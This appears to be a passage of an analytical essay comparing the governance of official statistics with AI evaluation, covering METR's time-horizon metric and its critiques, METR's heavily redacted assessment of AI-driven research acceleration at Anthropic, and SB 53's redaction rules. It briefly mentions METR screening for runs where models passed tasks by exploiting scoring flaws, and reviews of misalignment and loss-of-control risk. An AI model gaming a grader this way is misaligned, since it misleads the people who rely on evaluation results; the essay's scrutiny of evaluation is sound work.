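A published revision policy helped protect the American figures, although it did not stop Trump from dismissing McEntarfer, who was responsible for them. The Bureau had explained long before August 2025 when and why it would revise its estimates, so economists could quickly show that the changes followed the usual procedure. Without such a policy, outsiders would have found it much harder to tell an honest correction from a politically motivated one.

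Legal guarantees of independence also had a mixed record. A US regulation in force since December 2024 requires statistical agencies to control their own methods and the content and timing of their releases, and requires parent departments to keep politics out of them. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics continued to produce the job figures under these rules, but the Commerce Department later imposed its ban on statistical noise at the Census Bureau. The law sets a four-year term for the labour statistics commissioner but allows the president to end it early. Potok reports the monitoring project's finding that the commissioner's dismissal shows how an administration can disregard existing safeguards. Greece had a stronger rule on paper, but almost 16 years passed before the country's highest court applied it to Georgiou's revision.

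Outside checks were the best protection for the accuracy of the numbers, though neither Eurostat nor the IMF could protect the statisticians themselves. Eurostat could examine Greece's accounts and publicly refuse to endorse them, so its approval carried weight even while Greek prosecutors pursued the man who had compiled them. Argentina had no comparable supervisor, and the IMF took six years to censure it. In the meantime, the public depended on private estimates that the government tried to suppress.

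Britain has a permanent outside regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which judges official figures against a code of practice and publicly criticises ministers who misuse them. It answers to Parliament but belongs to the same authority as the main statistics office, which raises the question, also familiar from AI testing, of how independent a checker is from the body it checks. The regulator's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) describes a revised code, published in October 2025, that also sets standards for how public bodies use statistics. After a review of how well government was meeting these standards, the prime minister's office appointed a chief analyst, but many producers of statistics have yet to apply the code fully.

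A regulator of this kind could have examined the American revisions and said publicly whether the Bureau had followed its own rules, but it could not have reinstated McEntarfer.

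## METR's time horizon, an influential number with wide error bars

AI evaluation has no close equivalent of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, so outsiders who want to check a score depend on what the evaluator chooses to publish. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, releases the results and code behind its best-known number, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model can complete with a given probability. Statisticians, critics and hobbyists have used the results and code to recalculate the time horizon, and some of their answers differ from METR's.

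In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR says it aims to assess the near-term risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems, and to measure the capabilities that could lead to it. The time horizon has a much larger audience than most such work. Coast FM reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that on some days the whole technology world seemed to be waiting for the next update to METR's graph.

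### From timed tasks to a single number

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, because it was unclear what scores on existing benchmarks meant in the real world. Hours of human work are easier to interpret than a percentage on an unfamiliar test.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours.

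METR then hires people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its estimates, describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If nobody has completed a task, METR usually has a researcher or another expert estimate how long it would take.

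Next, the model attempts each task several times, using software that lets it run commands and write files. Staff look for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to match its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives p = ½, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

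horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. For an 80 percent success rate, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25, so the horizon is

12 × 0.25^(1/0.6) ≈ 12 × 0.099 ≈ 1.2 hours

A second model with the same 50 percent horizon but a slope of 1 would have an 80 percent horizon of three hours. The usual headline figure would be the same for both models, although the second would be much more reliable on tasks of an hour or two.

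METR plots each horizon against the model's release date, on a scale where equal steps represent doublings. The points lie close to a straight line, so growth has been exponential. In the original paper, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

### Why the intervals grew

In December 2025, METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

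METR calculates these intervals by drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, then refitting the curve to each sample. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results. For earlier models, it typically ran from about half the estimate to about double it, so the top was about four times the bottom. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the top was 11 or 12 times the bottom.

The intervals grew because the suite had few tasks left that the models could not do. It had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR needs many failures to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. When there are only a few, a random sample that omits some of them can raise the estimate by many hours.

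METR had tried to prevent this problem in January 2026 by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But timing people on such long tasks is expensive. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only five of the 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

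Longer tasks would narrow the intervals, but Cotra doubts that length would still mean the same thing. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can split a month-long project quite easily and should nearly always split a year-long one. If many long projects are collections of shorter ones, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead.

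### What the number does not mean

METR's own researchers have worked hard to correct people who read too much into the graph. Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the measure, wrote a METR note on its limitations in January 2026. The most common mistake is to think that a model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

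An employer also cannot safely hand over every task below the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, and METR cannot measure horizons at that level of reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite contains.

At its 50 percent horizon, a model may reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user would learn more from knowing which of these groups a task belonged to than from the average.

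The horizon also applies only to certain kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Even in software, the people METR times are new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in that time than what somebody who knows the project could. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. METR rates them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a single mistake has serious consequences, and the average task has 3.2.

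Kwa thinks people should care more about how fast the horizon is growing than about any one model's horizon. If every model's horizon were 50% too high, the doubling time would still be correct. Most of the serious criticism concerns whether the errors are that uniform across models.

### Objections to the tasks and the human timings

In early 2026, Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argued that the measure has too many compounding flaws to support any meaningful conclusion. His first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. In METR's original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. Those models are now far out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. The complaint about realism has held up better, and METR accepts much of it. Its researchers reported that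 models did worse on messier tasks, and later found that performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

Witkin is harsher about the human timings. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task in its main set. METR paid people by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Witkin points out that the speed bonus went only to the fastest person, so most participants may have earned more by working slowly. He also cites a small comparison by METR in which its own engineers fixed problems in its code 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors.

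The comparison is good evidence that familiarity with a project matters a lot, and METR says its timings probably overstate how long an expert would need. Witkin offers no direct evidence that hourly pay slowed anyone down. He also doesn't mention that METR ignores failed attempts, which is an error in the other direction. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR's average does not reflect this.

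The more important question is whether the errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose two models released a year apart have measured horizons of one hour and eight hours. That is three doublings in 12 months, or one every four months. If METR had overstated the length of one-hour tasks by a factor of two and eight-hour tasks by a factor of four, the real horizons would be 30 minutes and two hours. Growth would then be only two doublings, or one every six months. Witkin suspects a pattern like this because a specialist can save far more time on a long task than on one that takes a minute.

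METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared, but readers replied to it. One thought the graph clearly contained some information and asked Witkin to turn his objections into predictions that METR or another group could test. Another accepted much of the criticism of the timings but thought the steady trend mattered more than the exact values. A colleague had pointed out a related weakness to Kwa, who acknowledged that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most long tasks have no human timings.

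*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, tested several of these points. Witkin had predicted that intervals for the human times would be enormous. Including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for the models' horizons by 14 percent, and no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

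This supports METR on the trend but does not fully settle the matter. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and asked METR for the data. That bias would have the opposite effect to the one Witkin suspects. Until METR releases more about who did which task, nobody outside METR can tell whether either bias is large.

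Witkin also warned that models might have seen the answers in training, since some of the tasks or their solutions were public. Alexander Barry of METR checked this in March 2026 by removing the 34 public tasks from the enlarged suite. Most models' 50 percent horizons moved by 5 to 10 percent, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem found in several of the public tasks, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

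### The March 2026 correction and its aftermath

Barry's check was part of a wider review that followed a mistake in METR's software. Until March 3, 2026, the software penalized steep curves. Statisticians often use such penalties, known as regularization, to keep a model from fitting chance patterns. Here the penalty made the curves too shallow and raised the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older models. METR recorded the correction in the dated list of changes on its web page. Unlike the routine revisions to US job figures, which follow a published schedule, this correction was unplanned.

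The mistake was small compared with the intervals, but Barry wrote that one clear error raised the worry that there might be others. He also found that a model can do better on the test and receive a worse headline score. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which stretched it further to the right. Without those failures, the curve dropped more steeply, and the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled.

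The main sources of error that METR and ErnestScribbler identified affect the 50 percent horizon as follows.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50 percent horizon | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two either way | METR |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35 percent lower for recent models | METR |
| Random error in task lengths | About 30 percent lower for the best models, but possibly anywhere from 0 to 60 percent | METR |
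| Ignoring failed human attempts | 28 to 47 percent higher once included | ErnestScribbler |
| Human times wrong in the same direction throughout | Up to a factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

METR's published intervals cover only the first of these. Barry found that reasonable choices about the others usually keep an estimate within its interval, though partly because the intervals are so wide.

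### Whether hours are the right unit

The most thorough outside analysis, Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate question difficulty and student ability from the same set of answers. This let them estimate each task's difficulty largely from how the models did on it, then compare that difficulty with the time the task takes humans.

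Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph. The two researchers tested their method by predicting results for families of tasks they had left out of the fitting. It did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried.

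The change matters most for models from roughly the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original intervals. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the new horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of AI progress on these tasks but have somewhat misleading labels on its vertical axis. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no known measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does, so whether progress is "exponential" depends partly on the measure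 chosen.

The choice of measure can also make progress look faster than METR reports. People sometimes fail the tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the human participants. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

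The graph is still not a dependable forecast. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to the data, which fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa makes a similar point about the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses METR's trend. The date its model predicts for an AI that can fully automate coding varies from 2028 to 2050, depending on a single assumption about how quickly the growth of time horizons will accelerate.

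### The update of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, METR no longer relied mainly on the old suite to judge the newest models. In September it examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and concluded that the model was a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research. METR (2026) based the first conclusion mainly on the task of speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

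METR published its next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that were more open-ended.

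Models did much worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is harder when success is slow to confirm or hard to define. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who had earlier tested GPT-4 for memorised answers, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

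These results partly address Witkin's complaint about realism, because METR has now measured some of the work its earlier tests left out. They also suggest that a single time horizon could become more misleading if models keep improving faster on checkable tasks than on other work.

The gap may be large. A day after the update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. It extrapolated an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes.

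The comparison is less damaging to METR than it appears from the ratios. Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting scores from a different index. METR did not measure that figure, and had called anything above 16 hours unreliable. Some real requests inside a company may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, the error in the conversion would have to be enormous to account for the whole difference. The figures are a strong warning against treating a horizon on METR's tasks as a horizon for ordinary work.

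### What open data did for the number's standing

METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, which is still unusual for an AI benchmark. This openness changed the debate by letting critics work from METR's own material. Witkin used the public code to trace which tasks might have leaked into training data, and took much of his evidence against the human timings from METR's papers. Nguyen and Fithian could test a rival method on the same results. Outsiders in the census dispute, by contrast, could not separate the errors of the two methods they were comparing.

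The doubling time has held up better under this scrutiny than the individual horizons. METR and most of its critics and defenders now agree that a single model's horizon is very rough. They disagree mainly about what the trend implies for work outside the test. No survey has measured whether openness made people trust the number more, and the graph was already famous before most of the reanalyses. The March correction does not seem to have hurt the graph's reputation. In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler opened a post by noting that somebody had called it "the most important chart in the world".

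METR's openness has limits. It keeps about 85 percent of the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, so outsiders can recalculate a horizon but cannot rerun the test or judge whether most of the tasks are fair. METR also decides which models to measure and when to publish. Its web page lists several prominent models without horizons, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which METR attributes to limited capacity. Official statisticians announce their release dates in advance partly so that nobody has to take such explanations on trust. METR can also be open only with material it controls, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

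There is little evidence that policymakers have used the time horizon to make decisions. The AI laws in California and New York rely instead on computing power, which a developer can calculate without METR. The time horizon's influence on public debate is clearer. Witkin notes that Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the case for AI's importance through METR's benchmark.

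The number's legitimacy is therefore largely untested, because nobody has yet had to accept a decision against their interests based on it. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a 50 percent horizon above ten hours. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would have exceeded the threshold, but its developer could have replied that the interval began at 5.3 hours and that METR's own calculation without the public tasks gave just over seven. Kwa's advice to look at the trend and ignore small differences between models is sound for planning, but a regulator deciding whether a particular model may be released has to determine whether that model exceeds the threshold.

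## An outside assessment of Anthropic published with most of its key evidence removed

On November 5, 2026, two weeks before its update on model capabilities, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A company whose models help build better models could advance faster than outsiders can assess the results. The time horizon is little help in measuring this speedup, because the best evidence is inside the company, in the scores of unreleased models, training records and the experience of researchers. Anthropic showed METR much of this material, but before publication it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

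### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, partly because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment the same month. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". The company wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did. It also said evaluators should be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess.

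METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six evaluators received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies meter use of their models. METR used most of them for data analysis.

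*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from Anthropic's records of how they performed. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

The scores of unreleased models, even second-hand, make it much harder to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support that account. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

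### How METR reached "about twice"

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where an evaluator can clearly define success and check for it. The team said a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Its designers estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark from the same table of results, much as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's tasks. METR plotted the scores against time and compared two slopes:

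acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before then

Suppose Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards. The acceleration would be 1.9, which is METR's actual estimate, and the company would have made almost two years of progress at the old pace in a single year. But the ratio depends on the pace in the earlier period. If that period was unusually slow and Anthropic's normal pace was 12 points a year, the same 19 points would give an acceleration of only 1.6. METR recognised this possibility, since Anthropic did have a relatively slow stretch before late 2025.

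| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for uncertainty about which models to include or how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The assumed distribution matters because a point on the index has no natural size, a problem Gregory Lewis raised about measures of AI capability in general. When METR changed this assumption, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

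Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's analysis gives two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's older models may have received scores that were too low, which would exaggerate the company's later gains. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

Based on the published benchmark evidence, some acceleration is likely, but a doubling is only one of several plausible values. METR's overall judgment of "about twice" also drew on evidence that the public cannot see, so how confident readers should be in that number depends a good deal on how much they trust METR.

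### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change, but thinks that other causes unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR has no decisive evidence about the cause.

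Anthropic's staff disagreed on the answer. One researcher recalled that coding a single idea used to take a day or more, so staff left some experiments undone, but with AI they tested far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this figure very little weight.

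A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller gain for the company, because much of the time in AI research goes on waiting for training runs. Suppose that half of a project's time is hands-on work, which AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half is waiting, which AI does not shorten. The project then takes

½ × 1/12 + ½ ≈ 0.54

of its original time, so it finishes about 1.8 times faster. The split is invented, and people also tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, but the example shows why an employee's sense of speed is a poor measure of the company's.

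### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR did both. At the top of the assessment, it told readers that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

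METR found no obvious bottleneck, such as a shortage of some resource, that would prevent research from accelerating further over the next year. This is among its most consequential findings because it concerns where the trend is going. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, Mowshowitz notes, so readers cannot check whether METR overlooked a bottleneck.

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR also said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

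The reason for the redactions is plausible. A report explaining exactly how Anthropic had doubled its pace would help every competitor, and it could also speed up a race that Amodei says he wants to slow. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell whether a given redaction serves the public interest or the company's. Withholding evidence because it could help attackers raises different problems.

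The hidden evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the loss more serious, because other readers might have noticed an interpretation that the first group missed, whereas one honest witness could adequately report a single decisive measurement.

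### How the terms changed during 2026

METR had worked with Anthropic several times that year under different terms.

| Publication | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final wording |
| Review of the company's case on misalignment, October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
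| Assessment of AI research, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

For the September summary, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, was less extensive and based only on an internal version of the company's report. The reviewers had started before Anthropic announced the closer access, and expected different terms in future.

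Anthropic could have blocked the October review but removed nothing from it. Its power over the November report was narrower, yet it removed a great deal, probably because the November team had seen far more that was worth hiding. Readers therefore cannot judge an evaluator's independence by counting redactions. A report with no redactions may mean that the company was open, or that it never showed the evaluator anything sensitive.

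Earlier in the year, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which redactions mattered much less. The report covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Except where METR marked otherwise, none of the companies held back anything important to its conclusions. The report did not have to explain how one company had made its research faster, which may be an unusually valuable secret.

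### The early-warning threshold

Alongside the main assessment, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's own account of the danger, an August report that covers threats including misaligned AI and automated research. Benzinga (2026) reported Anthropic's public position at the time, which was that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's production software. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains.

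METR also read a private version, which Brinsa compares with the public one. The public text described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private text, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

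The public wording was true, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it was misleading because it presented what the company privately considered a close call as a fairly clear negative. The general warning about lower confidence did not make up for this, because it did not tell readers that the estimate was very close to two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework contains an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

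Whether Anthropic had crossed a line at two also depends on the comparison. The company asked how fast its research was going compared with the same research without AI. METR's headline estimate compares the company's progress with its own past, and includes every cause. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the added speed, AI's contribution alone would bring the rate to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

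times the earlier one, which is below two. But AI was already giving some help in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would come out higher. These differences are small beside the uncertainty in the estimates, and they are quite large enough to move a company from one side of a threshold to the other.

Anthropic also sets the threshold for automated AI research. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to that threshold among recent changes to its framework, along with changes to its rules on redaction and outside review. A revision may well be an improvement, particularly when old tests have stopped working. Still, the same company wrote the threshold, estimated its own position and decided how much of the estimate to publish. METR could check that estimate from the inside, and the public learned how close the call had been mainly because of METR.

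### How people received the result

In early coverage, AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

Mowshowitz readily accepted the result, which he thought had been obvious for some time. He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wanted fewer redactions, but preferred a redacted report to none. His agreement is weak evidence of METR's authority, because he already believed the conclusion. By his account, the report also led many other people to expect faster progress than they had before, which is stronger evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

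In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Ben Lorica (2026) also accepted the central finding after listing its weaknesses, which included the redactions, the spread of estimates and doubt over whether the gains extend to more complex work. He thought the assessment left open what meaningful independent evaluation would require. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

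Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the companion review. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's framework, it looked to her as though the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Six weeks earlier, writing in a personal capacity, she had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She also worried that talk of auditing AI companies was premature, because they seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute.

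The doubts were more about the evidence and the precision of the estimate than about its direction. Brinsa complains that the public received the verdict late and without the material needed to test it. Models may already be helping to build their successors while outsiders are still studying the previous generation, so late disclosure leaves less time for anyone to intervene.

Even so, METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgment, because it has published criticism that an evaluator merely wanting to please Anthropic would not have written. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's previous case that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because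 later tests and the lack of reports of automated research supported it.

But readers could judge less for themselves in November than in May. In May, anyone could follow the dispute over the survey and decide whether METR was being too strict. METR had used non-public material for that review too. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that this included a version of an earlier company report with five passages that the public version omits. But METR's main criticisms concerned evidence it could describe. In November, readers had to rely on the reviewer's good reputation in place of much of the argument.

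Showing the full evidence to people with a duty to keep it confidential could let more people examine it without helping competitors. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supported the idea. Members of Congress could then compare METR's conclusions with the evidence, though they would need expert help to interpret it, and people who distrust Congress might find its assurance no better than METR's.

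### What SB 53 allows

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

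The clause applies to a developer's own compliance documents, such as its safety framework and its summaries of risk assessments. It does not cover a report that METR chooses to publish, so Anthropic's rights over the November assessment came from its agreement with METR. If Anthropic had put the same evidence in a document required by SB 53, it could probably have withheld much of it as trade secrets, because unpublished ways of speeding up research are valuable only while rivals do not know them.

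METR's terms gave readers more than SB 53 does in one respect. The statute requires a developer to describe the kind of material it has removed and explain why, but not to say whether its conclusions depend on that material. A company could therefore comply by noting that it had withheld technical details as trade secrets, without telling readers that those details were the main support for its claim that a model is safe.

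The law is stronger on access for officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default. This requirement covers the unreleased models on which METR's estimate partly rests. But the company writes the summaries, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. The five-year rule provides another check because an investigator who obtained the original text could compare it with the published version and the company's stated reasons for the differences.

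## Danger claims whose details are withheld for security

Anthropic withheld most of METR's evidence about its research, mainly for commercial reasons. Other evidence about AI risk is dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack could help someone else plan another, and a description of a flaw in encryption shows attackers where to look. Even a developer that wanted to be completely open would have to withhold some of this evidence, so outsiders must decide how far to believe claims whose evidence they cannot see.

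### How Anthropic reached "cannot rule out"

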